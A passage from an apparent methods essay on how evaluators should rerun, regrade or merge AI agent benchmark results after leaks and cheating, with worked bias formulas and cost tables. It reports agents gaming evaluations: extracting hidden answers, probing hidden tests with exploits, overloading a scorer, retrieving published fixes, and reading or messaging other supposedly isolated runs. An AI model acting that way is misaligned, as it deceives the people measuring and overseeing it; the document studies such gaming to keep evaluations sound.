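The running numbers show how large this bias can be. Suppose that each run either passes or fails, so that 90% of the contaminated runs passed. The evaluator reruns only those, and 40% pass again. The average becomes 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.598, slightly below the correct 0.61. Now suppose that the exploit was useless, and only 40% of the contaminated runs passed in the first place. Keeping the scores would have given exactly 0.61, but rerunning the passes alone gives 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.538. The shortfall is pb(1 − c), so it grows as the exploit becomes less helpful. (This assumes that a run that passed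 is no likelier to pass again than one that failed. If the passes came from easier problems, the shortfall is smaller.)

The error is probably tiny on BrowseComp, because an agent that has read the answer will rarely get the question wrong. It could be larger on a benchmark like PBT-Bench, where an agent that had seen the backup still had to write a working test. Jing and colleagues avoided this error by rerunning affected groups regardless of their scores.

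### When the choice decides the result

The choice of how to treat contaminated runs matters more when those runs contribute more to the score. METR, which tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities, encountered an extreme case in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, roughly the number of hours a skilled person needs for a software task that the model completes half the time. On METR's standard agent harness, Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model METR had tested. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

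METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). As in the invented condition, zeroing gave the lowest estimate, dropping the middle one and keeping the highest, but here the highest is at least 24 times the lowest.

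The enormous interval around the 71-hour estimate is a real example of emptied groups. METR explains that discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of its informative long tasks. It had few long tasks to begin with. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Sol therefore falls below Mythos Preview if cheating counts as failure and far above it if cheating counts as success.

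METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but based this instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. None of the three treatments estimates how Sol would have performed with the exploits closed. Estimating that would have required repairing the tasks and running them again, a considerable job because the exploits differed from task to task. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions influences how often models cheat. If so, the 11.3-hour figure depends on METR's wording as well as on Sol's ability.

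On OWE-Bench, by contrast, Cole and colleagues zeroed the eight exploit runs that had earned a reward, and no model's average fell by more than 0.13 points. Keeping the scores would have changed no rank. The zeroed and kept averages are so close that the clean-harness scores must be close to both, so rerunning eight attempts of up to 18 hours each would have added almost no information. Cole and colleagues also released the eight runs' original scores so readers can apply a different treatment.

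The meaning of a zero depends on the scale. On OWE-Bench, 0% is the score of the starting solution that each agent receives, so a zeroed run gets the same credit as an agent that changed nothing. Cole and colleagues mention that PostTrainBench, on which agents train a language model, similarly gives a flagged run the score of the untrained base model. If an agent that changed nothing would score 30%, giving a contaminated run 0% would punish it beyond withholding credit. An evaluator who wants only to withhold credit should instead assign the score of an agent that changed nothing.

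### When regrading is enough

Regrading produces new scores with the least compute, because no agent has to run. It gives the score the run would have received on a corrected harness if the fault was only in the scoring and the agent would have acted the same way without it.

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes a fault that passes this test, although no agent exploited it. HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, includes a benchmark in which an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models in two agent programs, one written for that benchmark and one general-purpose. The general-purpose program scored 13 points lower on the 41 of 50 tasks that involve the reservation database.

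The scorer ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose agent often finished with a message that did not trigger the ending. The scorer had therefore run on only 51% of that agent's runs, compared with 98% of the specialized agent's, and HAL had stored the rest as failures. Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions in a copy of the benchmark and applied the benchmark's own scoring rule. The general-purpose agent's average rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the two agents tied overall.

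Much of the gain came from tasks where the correct outcome was to leave the database unchanged, which an agent can achieve by doing nothing. The average also rose on tasks that required a change, from 0.28 to 0.33, and all 23 newly passing runs on those tasks had made the required change. The agents had done this work before scoring, so rerunning them would only have added random variation.

Regrading would not fix the PBT-Bench leak, because the leak affected the agents' work and regrading only scores that work again. The tests that agents wrote after reading a backup work, so a scorer would accept them however many times it ran.

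When a run exploited the scorer, regrading may or may not give the result a clean harness would have produced. For the agents that overloaded the server, a corrected scorer would reject the overload, so regrading would turn their passes into failures. Failure is also the right clean-harness result if the agent got no feedback and would have submitted the same attack anyway. But if the harness told the agent midway that the overload had succeeded, the agent may have stopped there, whereas on a corrected harness it would have continued and perhaps found the intended attack. In that case regrading has the same effect as zeroing. In the invented condition it would give 0.49, and the evaluator would need a rerun to reach 0.61.

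### A regrade is a new measurement

A corrected scorer may include changes other than the correction. Liu regraded saved runs from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark that offers regrading as a way to keep old results comparable. The maintainers had announced one change, to the scoring of banking tasks. It worked as intended, in that no pass became a failure in the regraded runs. It still reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs of entries on the 17-entry leaderboard and moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

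Another release changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks without warning that scores would no longer be comparable. When Liu regraded 800 older runs with it, 77 results flipped, some in each direction, and models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points.

In the worst case, the regrading program misread the format of four files from telecom tasks and rebuilt the test environment without some of the tools that the original runs had used. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The program printed warnings about individual tool calls, but it raised no error and reported the new scores as usual. An evaluator who was regrading because of suspected cheating might easily have taken the drop as confirmation.

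The saved records can also be misleading. HAL's scorer determined the correct final state by running the reference solution in the agent's own environment, which added those steps to the list of the agent's actions. Liu found the scorer's steps in 68% of 2,334 public records. In 58 of these, the agent had called no tools, but the record lists the complete correct sequence. Searching these lists for agents that knew the answer would therefore flag runs that hadn't cheated, and replaying them would score the scorer's steps along with the agent's.

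The best protection against regrading errors is to regrade some runs whose scores are not in doubt and check whether the results match the old ones. Liu did this for the HAL correction. Running the scorer again at the recorded endings reproduced the stored result for all 1,951 runs that HAL had scored. Replaying only the agent's own actions reproduced it for 97% of the specialized agent's runs but only 84% of the general-purpose agent's. Nearly all of the general-purpose agent's mismatches were runs that passed under HAL but failed in the replay, so the corrected 0.43 is more likely to be too low than too high.

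Liu also recommends that leaderboards state which scorer version produced each score and publish the task-by-task changes when they regrade. For a contaminated benchmark, regrading every run in every condition, flagged or not, is safest. If only the flagged runs are regraded, the effects of any unrelated change in the new scorer will look like effects of the exploit.

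## How much to rerun: the run, the group, the condition or everything

Rerunning every run of the invented condition gives its clean-harness score of 0.61, but evaluators often rerun less. The smallest rerun replaces only flagged runs. Anthropic did this for the multi-agent BrowseComp score, replacing only the flagged runs whose answers had counted as correct. A group rerun replaces every run in a run group with at least one flag. Jing and colleagues used this rule on PBT-Bench. A condition rerun replaces all the runs of one model with one prompt. The largest rerun covers every condition in the comparison, flagged or not.

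### The error that a partial rerun leaves

Replacing only some of the runs can leave the average wrong even if the detector is perfect and every new run is clean. For example, rolling many fair dice and rerolling each 1 and 2 once gives an average of about 4.2 instead of 3.5. The kept dice all show 3 or higher, so they average 4.5, while the rerolled dice average the usual 3.5.

If agents tend to exploit a benchmark when a run is going badly, unflagged runs are a selected sample in the same way. In the invented condition, a share p = 0.3 of runs are contaminated. The clean runs average a = 0.7, and the contaminated runs would have averaged b = 0.4 without the exploit, a gap of d = a − b = 0.3. The example assumes that all problems are equally hard, so the gap comes entirely from luck within runs, and that the repair only closes the exploit.

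A new run on the clean harness averages (1 − p)a + pb, or a − pd, where d = a − b. An old run that the evaluator keeps averages a, which is too high by pd = 0.09. The error in the merged average is therefore pd times the share of runs in it that are old. Rerunning only the flagged runs keeps a share 1 − p of the old runs. Rerunning whole groups keeps an old run only if all k runs in its group are clean, which has probability (1 − p)^k if runs are independent.

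| Scope | Share of old runs kept | Error left | Error with p = 0.3, k = 3 | Merged average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged runs | 1 − p | p(1 − p)d | +0.063 | 0.673 |
| Affected groups | (1 − p)^k | p(1 − p)^k d | +0.031 | 0.641 |
| Whole condition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.610 |

Rerunning the other conditions as well would not change this average. It matters only for comparisons between conditions.

The assumption about equally hard problems matters. In the previous section's other version of the condition, all the contaminated runs fell on hard problems, where every run would average 0.40 on a clean harness. A replacement run faces the same hard problem, so it also averages 0.40, and a flagged-only rerun gives exactly 0.61. The d in the formulas is therefore the gap between clean and contaminated runs on the same problem. Roth and colleagues found that exploitation mostly rose with difficulty,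 so this gap is probably smaller than the gap across the whole benchmark. It could be negative, for example if agents find a leaked file only in their more thorough runs. The merged average would then be too low.

This selection effect also occurs when nobody is cheating. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents thousands of times from points partway through failed runs, to estimate the chance of success from each point. They excluded and reran any attempt in which a memory monitor or the operating system killed a process. This removed 178 attempts, mostly on one problem where the natural wrong repair is an endless loop. Attempts with that repair were going to fail, so resampling "can only raise" the estimate there, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge.

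Some evaluators repeat a flagged run until it comes out clean. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can diagnose bugs in distributed systems, describes discarding flagged attempts and rerunning until every bug had three clean ones. If the exploit stays open, this takes more runs than dropping the contaminated ones and is no more accurate. Both methods give 0.70 in the invented condition because they count only runs in which the agent didn't cheat. In *DistDebug-Bench* the error can hardly exceed 1% of d, because the evaluators had already removed the later code changes that contained the fixes, and their check then flagged at most 1.1% of any model's attempts.

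### The any-of-three rule on PBT-Bench

Rerunning the whole group instead of only the flagged runs halves the error when p = 0.3, but it helps much less when contamination is rare. At PBT-Bench's overall rate of 8%, the remaining error is 0.074d after rerunning only the flagged runs and 0.062d after rerunning their groups. At that rate, most clean runs are in groups with no flagged runs, so both rules keep them.

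These figures assume that contamination was equally likely everywhere, whereas the flags on PBT-Bench were heavily clustered. The published counts allow a better estimate. A group of three runs is mixed with probability 3p(1 − p), so a third of the share of mixed groups estimates the average of p(1 − p), even if p differs from group to group. With 160 mixed groups out of 1,600, a flagged-only rerun would have left an error of about 0.033d. The 129 groups with exactly one flag similarly imply that the group rerun left at most 0.027d. (Both estimates take the flags as correct and d as the same everywhere.)

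With d = 0.3, the selection error averages 1.0 percentage point across the 16 conditions for the flagged-only rerun and at most 0.8 for the group rerun. The group rule therefore removed at least a fifth of a small error, but it required rerunning 289 runs that had no flag. The selection error is smaller than the sampling noise, since the 95% confidence interval around a PBT-Bench average typically extends 3.8 points either way. Adding more problems of the same kind would narrow that interval but would not reduce the selection error.

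A better reason for the group rule is that it keeps all runs in a group on one harness. Rerunning only the flagged runs would have left 160 groups with both old and new runs, which matters for any measure that compares runs within a group. Jing and colleagues, for example, count a condition as reliably covering a bug if at least two of its three runs find it. If one run comes from the old harness and two from the new, a disagreement between them might reflect the agent's inconsistency or a difference between the harnesses. The group rule also replaces some contaminated runs that the detector missed, as explained earlier.

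Group reruns have none of these advantages when there is only one run per problem, because rerunning the group is then the same as rerunning only the flagged run.

### When to rerun a whole condition

Weak detection is one good reason to rerun a whole condition. If the detector misses contaminated runs, the kept sample contains their inflated scores as well as the luckier clean runs. In the invented condition the contaminated runs scored 0.9, and the errors are as follows if the misses are independent:

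| Share of contaminated runs caught | Flagged runs replaced | Affected groups replaced | Condition replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.063 | +0.031 | 0 |
| 80% | +0.080 | +0.046 | 0 |
| 50% | +0.107 | +0.077 | 0 |

At a catch rate of 50%, rerunning only the flagged runs removes less than a third of the original 0.15 error, and rerunning the group removes about half.

A leak that reached every run is another reason to rerun everything, because there are no clean runs to keep. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that extract facts from electronics datasheets, a code review found that the agent's prompt contained answers to the questions it was graded on. The researchers fixed the prompt and reran every condition. This removed the leak from the scores, but they warn that "Re-running the numbers does not re-make the decisions". They had chosen some grading rules while the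 leak was present, including a confidence threshold for three claims about one component, and never revisited them.

If an evaluator finds the leak before publication, the simplest course is to publish only scores from the repaired harness. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two models from the company Poolside, says that agents could find solutions to all four of its agent benchmarks, either in version histories or through web searches. Poolside removed the leaking histories and took every reported score from runs on the patched versions. The patches did not stop agents from searching the web for solutions, so Poolside also checked the runs with a language model and by hand, and found no significant cheating.

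When most runs are contaminated, rerunning every group with a flagged run means rerunning nearly the whole condition. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an audit by the coding company Cursor of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. In 63% of the problems that Claude Opus 4.8 solved at its highest effort setting, the agent had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. If 63% of all runs were contaminated, only about 5% of three-run groups would have no flagged runs. Keeping those few groups would make little sense, since they would be the most strongly selected.

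### Comparing conditions with unequal contamination

A partial rerun may leave different errors in the conditions being compared. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports confirmed cheating on SWE-bench Pro in 12 of 49 passing runs by Claude Opus 4.7 (24%) and 36 of 49 by Claude Fable 5 (73%). The setups were not matched for access to the internet or version history, and the rates are shares of passing runs, not of all runs. The rates are still useful as example values for p.

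| Contamination rate | Error after a flagged-only rerun | Error after a group rerun (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0.185d | 0.105d |
| 73% | 0.195d | 0.014d |
| Difference | 0.010d | 0.092d |

The group rerun leaves a smaller error in each condition but a much larger difference between the two errors. With d = 0.3 for both models, it would favor the less contaminated model by 2.8 percentage points, whereas the flagged-only rerun would favor the more contaminated one by only 0.3 points. The group rule replaces almost all of the heavily contaminated model's runs but keeps 43% of the other model's, and those are a selected sample because they all come from groups with no flagged runs. With three runs per group, the error from the group rerun peaks at a contamination rate of 25%. Reducing the error in each average does not necessarily improve the comparison, so if the gap between two models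 matters, it is safer to rerun both conditions completely.

Contamination can be very uneven across setups. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* describes a benchmark that the software company Superconductor built from ten changes to its own code. Of 339 runs across 38 agent setups, 49 had retrieved the real solution. Seven of those came from the top-ranked setup, Grok 4.5 at its highest effort setting in the Cursor coding tool, which had at most about ten runs. After Superconductor closed the leaks and reran the benchmark, this setup fell to eighth place. The leaks probably explain much of the fall, but some of it may be chance. With about nine runs per setup, the setup that ranks first is likely to have been lucky and would tend to drop on any rerun.

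### Choosing runs by exposure

Both partial rules are biased because they select runs by what the agent did. The alternative, suggested earlier as a safeguard against weak detection, is to repeat every run on the problems where the leak was present. The agent's behavior then doesn't affect which runs are kept, so the merged average has no selection error, however large d is.

This would have suited PBT-Bench if the backups appeared on the same problems every time. The flags covered 224 groups in six models, and so at most 12 conditions. Each problem has one group per condition, so at least 19 problems, and possibly many more, had a readable backup at some point. Rerunning just 19 problems in all 16 conditions would take 912 runs, compared with 672 under the group rule.

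When a leak is confined to known problems, there is little reason to rerun whole conditions, because rerunning the unaffected problems would not remove any contamination.

### Removing a problem from both sides

Evaluators who compare two agents can also avoid a rerun by discarding every problem on which either agent cheated. In *Ouroboros*, Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) did this when they compared a coding agent that can modify its own program, also called Ouroboros, with OpenAI's Codex on SWE-bench Pro. Both agents used the same language model, and both had reached reference solutions through web searches or version histories. Of the 655 problems that remained after the filter, Ouroboros solved 58.2% and Codex 59.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.40). Razzhigaev and colleagues say that this result reversed the interpretation of the raw gap.

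The filter is fair in one respect, because it leaves both agents with the same problems, while dropping only each agent's own contaminated runs would have left them with different sets. Whether the filter also removes selection bias depends on why the agents cheated.

Suppose two agents both score 0.61 on the clean harness and attempt each problem once. One exploits 30% of the problems, as in the invented condition, and the other never cheats. If the exploits occur only because some problems are hard, the filter removes those problems from both agents' results. Both agents then average 0.70 on the remaining problems, and the tie is correct, although 0.70 overstates either agent's ability on the full benchmark.

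If the cheating agent instead cheats after bad luck in a run, its remaining runs are the lucky ones and average 0.70. The honest agent's remaining runs have ordinary luck and average 0.61, so filtering puts the cheating agent nine points ahead of an equally capable one. In general, the error in the gap between two agents' scores is the difference between their values of pd. This error may be small for Ouroboros and Codex, since they share a model and both cheated, but the filtered scores alone aren't enough to confirm that.

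The missing problems could also change which agent ranks higher on the full benchmark. The public set of SWE-bench Pro has 731 problems, according to OpenAI, so the filter removed 76 if both agents attempted all of them. Codex solved about eight more of the remaining problems than Ouroboros. Ouroboros would lead on the full set if it solved at least nine more of those 76 than Codex on a sealed harness. The filtered result is still good evidence that the agents are close on problems where neither cheated.

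Rerunning the 76 problems with both agents would have taken 152 runs instead of 1,462 and would have restored the missing problems. The runs on the other 655 problems would still be a selected sample, so this is a compromise for evaluators who can't do two complete reruns.

### Runs that contaminate one another

All the calculations so far assume that runs are independent. If one run can leave something behind that another can access, a flag on a single run is little evidence of how far the contamination spread.

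BrowseComp agents left traces of their searches on the public web. Some commercial websites automatically turn a visitor's search query into a permanent page that search engines can index. The agents entered long, distinctive queries on such sites, and Anthropic found that later agents came across the resulting pages. One correctly concluded that several AI agents had searched for the same puzzle before. Even if a page doesn't contain the answer, it may show an earlier agent's guesses or how that agent broke the question into parts. It is unclear whether these pages helped any agent find an answer.

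These traces accumulate, so a rerun on the live web may be more exposed to them than the original run was. They also carry over between conditions, because one model's queries create pages that another model can find. Blocking known addresses is not enough, since each round of runs can create more pages. It is cleaner to rerun all the compared conditions against a stored copy of the web from before the first run, or to prevent the agents' queries from reaching sites that publish them.

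Agents on the same computer can also find each other's work. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that read a parallel run's unfinished solution through a version-control database the runs shared. In two other runs, agents saved notes for future runs, though no later run loaded them. The researchers discarded the contaminated attempts and redid them from scratch in new locations. They could not rule out similar contact among six earlier runs that had shared a database. They argue that such contact would not have affected their main conclusion about those six runs, which concerned answers that some agents had written directly into their programs.

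Good records can keep a rerun small. *Scientific Agents* (2026) reports that its evaluators had not logged which container, or isolated workspace, each run used, so they could not tell which runs had shared one. They found no sign that any agent had read another's results, but any such sign would have made every run suspect. The paper recommends giving each run a fresh, isolated workspace. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents working on the security benchmark ExploitGym in July 2026 communicated with one another although they were meant to be isolated.

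Runs can also interfere with each other without sharing answers. In a later evaluation on PBT-Bench, a harness fault let one process stop another's agents. Jing and colleagues identified 106 affected runs out of 1,500 and excluded them. Longer runs were exposed to the fault for more time, so the excluded runs may have been harder than average. For Claude Opus 4.8 under the Hypothesis prompt, the average is 81.2% without the excluded runs and 76.5% if they count as zero. At the paper's prices, rerunning all 106 would have cost roughly $100.

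In each of these cases, the evaluator should rerun all the runs that could have affected one another through a shared folder, computer, account or website. Those runs may be only part of one condition, or they may include runs outside all the conditions.

### What the reruns cost

Jing and colleagues paid $2,288 to model providers for the main evaluation of 4,800 runs, an average of 48 cents per run. The runs took about 200 hours on one large server. At those averages, the possible reruns would have cost:

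| Scope on PBT-Bench | Runs | Model cost | Server time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged runs | 383 | $180 | 16 hours |
| Affected groups | 672 | $320 | 28 hours |
| All conditions, 19 exposed problems | 912 | $430 | 38 hours |
| All conditions of the six affected models | 3,600 | $1,700 | 150 hours |
| Everything | 4,800 | $2,300 | 200 hours |

The averages combine models with very different costs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $2.10 per run under the Hypothesis prompt, while the 13 cheapest of the 16 conditions averaged 25 cents. So the 672 reruns may have cost much less or much more than $320, depending on which models had flagged runs.

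Rerunning all six affected models would have cost about $1,400 more than the group rule. With d = 0.3, this would have removed an average error of at most 0.8 points, though the error could be larger in a condition with many flags. A small research team could reasonably choose to save that money. But it is not a large sum for a published benchmark, and Jing and colleagues later spent about $1,750 on additional evaluations. They could also have spent the money on rerunning only the conditions with the most flags and those that their conclusions about the two prompts depended on.

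On other benchmarks, a complete rerun can be impractical or impossible. A single attempt on OWE-Bench can last 18 hours, and a provider may have withdrawn the model by the time someone finds the leak. The evaluator can then report a range without any new runs, from the average with the exploiting runs scored as zero to the average with their original scores kept.

### Choosing a scope

An evaluator can go down the following table and stop at the first row that applies.

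| Situation | What to rerun | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The zeroed and kept averages lead to the same decision | Nothing | The exact clean-harness score |
| The model is no longer available | Nothing; report the range between the zeroed and kept averages | Where in that range the score lies |
| Runs could reach one another's work | Every run that shared the folder, computer, account or website | Contact that left no record |
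| The leak was present only on problems that the evaluator can list | Every run on those problems, in all compared conditions | Whether the list is complete |
| The leak reached every run, or a close comparison involves unequal contamination | All compared conditions | Choices that developers made while the leak was open |
| The detector is weak, or many of one condition's runs have flags | The whole condition | Its comparison with conditions on the old harness |
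| Flags are few and reliable, with several runs per problem | Every run in an affected group | An error of about p(1 − p)^k d |
| Flags are few and reliable, with one run per problem | The flagged runs, whether they passed or failed | An error of about p(1 − p)d |

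## Carrying out the rerun and merging the results

An evaluator who reruns part of a benchmark already knows the old scores and may hope for a particular result. The rerun also takes place weeks or months after the original runs, when more than the leak may have changed. The following order of work limits both risks:

1. Before seeing any new score, write down which runs to replace, what makes a new run invalid and how to merge the results.
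2. Close the leak, check that it is closed, and record the exact version of the repaired harness.
3. Keep the model, prompt, time limits, tools and hardware as they were.
4. Run the affected groups together with a random sample of unaffected groups.
5. Search the new runs with the detector that flagged the old ones.
6. Replace all the old records of each affected group.
7. Recalculate every published figure that depends on the replaced runs.
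8. Keep the old runs, marked as replaced.

### Why the rule comes first

Some new runs will fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a lost connection to the model, and the evaluator has to repeat those. Without a written rule for which runs to repeat, the evaluator can easily repeat runs that merely scored badly. Retrying until a run works raises the average because only bad results are replaced.

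Suppose each run in the invented condition has a 61% chance of passing on the clean harness and otherwise fails. If the evaluator repeats every failed run once and keeps the better result, the average pass rate rises to 0.61 + 0.39 × 0.61 = 0.85. Repeating only one failure in ten, chosen because those runs looked like glitches, still adds 2.4 percentage points.

Real gains are smaller, because agents never solve some problems no matter how often they try. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, an agent that averaged 34.4% reached 52.9% with five tries. It would have reached 88% if all problems had been equally hard for it. In Shen and colleagues' base runs, the agent solved 77 of 150 tasks in all eight attempts and 28 in none, so retries could have helped on only the other 45.

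Several recent benchmarks have published rules that prevent selective reruns. According to *Async-RBench* (2026), a low score never justifies a rerun, a rerun replaces the attempt it repeats, and evaluators never pick the best of several valid attempts. *OptiArena* (2026) allows reruns if the evaluation software crashes or the connection to the model temporarily fails, but not if an agent makes a destructive edit or writes code that times out. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), which compares two harnesses, applies the same retry policy to both.

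The hard cases are failures that the agent may have caused. *InfraBench* (2026) repeats an attempt if the setup fails before the agent starts, but counts the attempt once the agent has started. An agent that disables its own network connection therefore gets a low score and no second attempt. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) likewise counts running out of memory as the agent's failure, whereas Shen and colleagues repeated such attempts. Both rules are defensible, but the choice affects the score, so the evaluator should make it before knowing which runs it will help.

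*Accelerate Bench* also had to choose among surplus runs. For eight agents, it scored 768 runs and set aside 349 with connection failures, cancellations and similar faults. In 49 groups, it had more than the three valid runs it needed, with 65 extra runs in total. It kept the three most recent valid runs in each group, regardless of score.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026), a study of how often agents damage business databases, went further and set the criteria before the test models had any contact with the harness. Khurdi counted a run once a request reached the model, even if the run later hit an error. One batch of 16 attempts didn't count because the provider rejected every request. An evaluator responding to an exploit has already seen the old scores, but can still adopt a rule this precise for the new runs.

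### Closing the leak and nothing else

Jing and colleagues name the exact revision of the PBT-Bench code that fixed the leak. Before paying for new runs, an evaluator can set up each affected problem on the repaired harness, without running an agent, and confirm the leaked file is gone. The evaluator can also run the reference solution on each problem to confirm it can still be solved. PBT-Bench has a reference test for every bug, so this check requires no calls to a model.

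If the evaluator fixes other known faults at the same time as the leak, nobody can tell how much of the change in scores came from closing the leak. Ordinary repairs alone can change scores and rankings. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, describe repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out in a command-line terminal. The repairs were mostly for unclear instructions, broken outside dependencies and tight resource limits. They ran 19 agents on the old and new versions. The largest gain was more than ten percentage points, some agents moved by up to three ranks, and the two weakest agents lost accuracy. If other repairs can't wait, the evaluator should rerun every condition on the new version.

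Benchmark maintainers can use version numbers to show users what to do with old results after a repair. In the scheme that Terminal-Bench introduced with version 4.0, users must rerun their agents if the first number changes. If the second changes, regrading is enough, and if the third changes, they can reuse the old results. Removing a leaked answer alters what the agent can see, so it requires a change in the first number. Terminal-Bench lists "eliminating reward hacks" under regrading, but regrading is enough only if the flaw did not influence the agent's work.

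### What else can change between the two dates

A company that hosts a model can change it without changing its name. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the same one-letter prompt every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers offer particular models. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first words. In just over four months, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. At that rate, an endpoint has about a one-in-five chance of changing within three months.

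The risk varied between providers. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 changes they did find involved models with open weights, which several companies may host in different ways. They could not confirm the changes, and their test can detect a single step of extra training, so some of the changes may have had no noticeable effect on benchmark scores. A dated model name offers limited protection because the provider can still change how it runs the model behind that name, as *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out.

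Jing and colleagues accessed their models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. An evaluator using such a service can record which provider answered and request the same one for the rerun. Khurdi did this and also turned off automatic switching between providers.

Default settings can also change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its coding agent, from high to medium on March 4, 2026 and reversed the change on April 7. An evaluator who used the default in February and again in mid-March would have compared high effort with medium. On April 16 Anthropic also added an instruction to keep answers short, then removed it four days later after one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. These changes did not affect evaluators who called the models directly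 from their own harness.

Setting every option explicitly avoids such surprises only if the settings reach the model. In later PBT-Bench runs, Jing and colleagues requested extra-high reasoning effort for some runs of Claude Opus 4.8 and left the setting blank for others. The agent software never passed the request on, so all the runs used the provider's default. Khurdi's logs show an output limit of 16,384 tokens, but the limit in force was 4,096. Saving the requests the harness sent is therefore safer than relying on a configuration file.

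### Hardware, time limits and the web

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measures how computing resources affect benchmark scores. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same tasks and harness. The strictest setting shut down an agent's workspace as soon as it exceeded the resources recommended for the task, while the most generous had no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than at the strictest setting (p < 0.01).

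Increasing resources up to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change significantly, since most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, agents began to succeed with approaches that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages. The success rate rose by almost 4 points, while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points. On SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

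For PBT-Bench, Jing and colleagues ran up to 20 agents at once on a server with 96 processor cores. Running 60 at once to finish sooner could change the resources available to each agent, even if the evaluator didn't edit any settings. Anthropic recommends skepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

Time limits can affect scores even more. Buchanan and colleagues report that more than half of the failed attempts on the repaired Terminal-Bench ran out of time. When they extended the limit, a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 disappeared. An unchanged model could therefore score lower if its service is slower on the day of the rerun. Anthropic's staff had the impression that pass rates vary with the time of day, though they have not measured this. Spreading the new runs over several days and times of day reduces the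 risk.

Online material also changes over time. Terminal-Bench (2026) found nine tasks in which something outside the benchmark, such as a software package, had changed after release. The maintainers had frozen the agents' workspaces, but the agents could still download newer material from the internet.

### A control sample to measure drift

Any such change can alter the affected groups' new scores, as can the repair. To separate the two effects, the evaluator can also rerun a random sample of unaffected groups. Closing the leak should not change their scores, so any difference beyond chance comes from drift, meaning everything else that changed between the original runs and the rerun.

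METR (2026) made a similar comparison when it revised its tasks and switched evaluation software at the same time. To isolate the software's effect, METR ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on the old system, and the other three models showed no significant difference. Since drift can affect one model and not another, the control groups should come from the same conditions as the affected groups, in the same proportions.

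Suppose the invented benchmark of 100 problems has ten conditions, and so 1,000 run groups, of which 200 are affected. The evaluator reruns those and a random 200 of the other 800:

| Run groups | Old average | New average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 0.74 | 0.62 | −0.12 |
| Control sample | 0.68 | 0.64 | −0.04 |
| Affected minus control | | | −0.08 |

The control groups lost 4 points although they had no exploit to remove. The affected groups lost 12 points, so about 4 of those are drift and 8 come from the repair. The affected groups make up a fifth of the benchmark, so replacing their scores lowers the overall average by 2.4 points, of which 0.8 is drift.

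These estimates are rough even with 200 groups on each side. If single runs on a problem vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval is ±3.4 points for the change in the control groups and ±4.8 points for the difference. That standard deviation is realistic for PBT-Bench, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's three passes through the 100 problems differed by up to 4.3 points under one prompt and 7.6 under the other.

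A much smaller control sample, such as 25 groups, would be of little use because the interval around the drift would extend almost 10 points either way. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) similarly reports that two evaluations of the same model differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks, but by about 11 points on one with only 50 tasks. For PBT-Bench, a control sample as large as the set of 224 affected groups would have added about $320 at the average cost per run.

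The selection effect from the previous section can also mislead the check. If the groups without a flagged run were luckier than average, their scores will tend to fall on any rerun. In the invented condition, they would fall from 0.70 to 0.61 even without drift. The affected groups would have been unluckier than average, aside from the exploit's help, so chance alone would tend to raise their scores on a rerun. Both shifts make the repair's effect look smaller than it was. To avoid this, the evaluator can draw the control groups from problems where the leak was never present and rerun every group on the problems where it was present.

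If the control sample shows substantial drift, rerunning all the compared conditions over the same period is better than subtracting an uncertain estimate of the drift from the scores. The rerun makes the comparison fair, but it can't restore the old version of a model that the provider has changed.

### Searching the new runs

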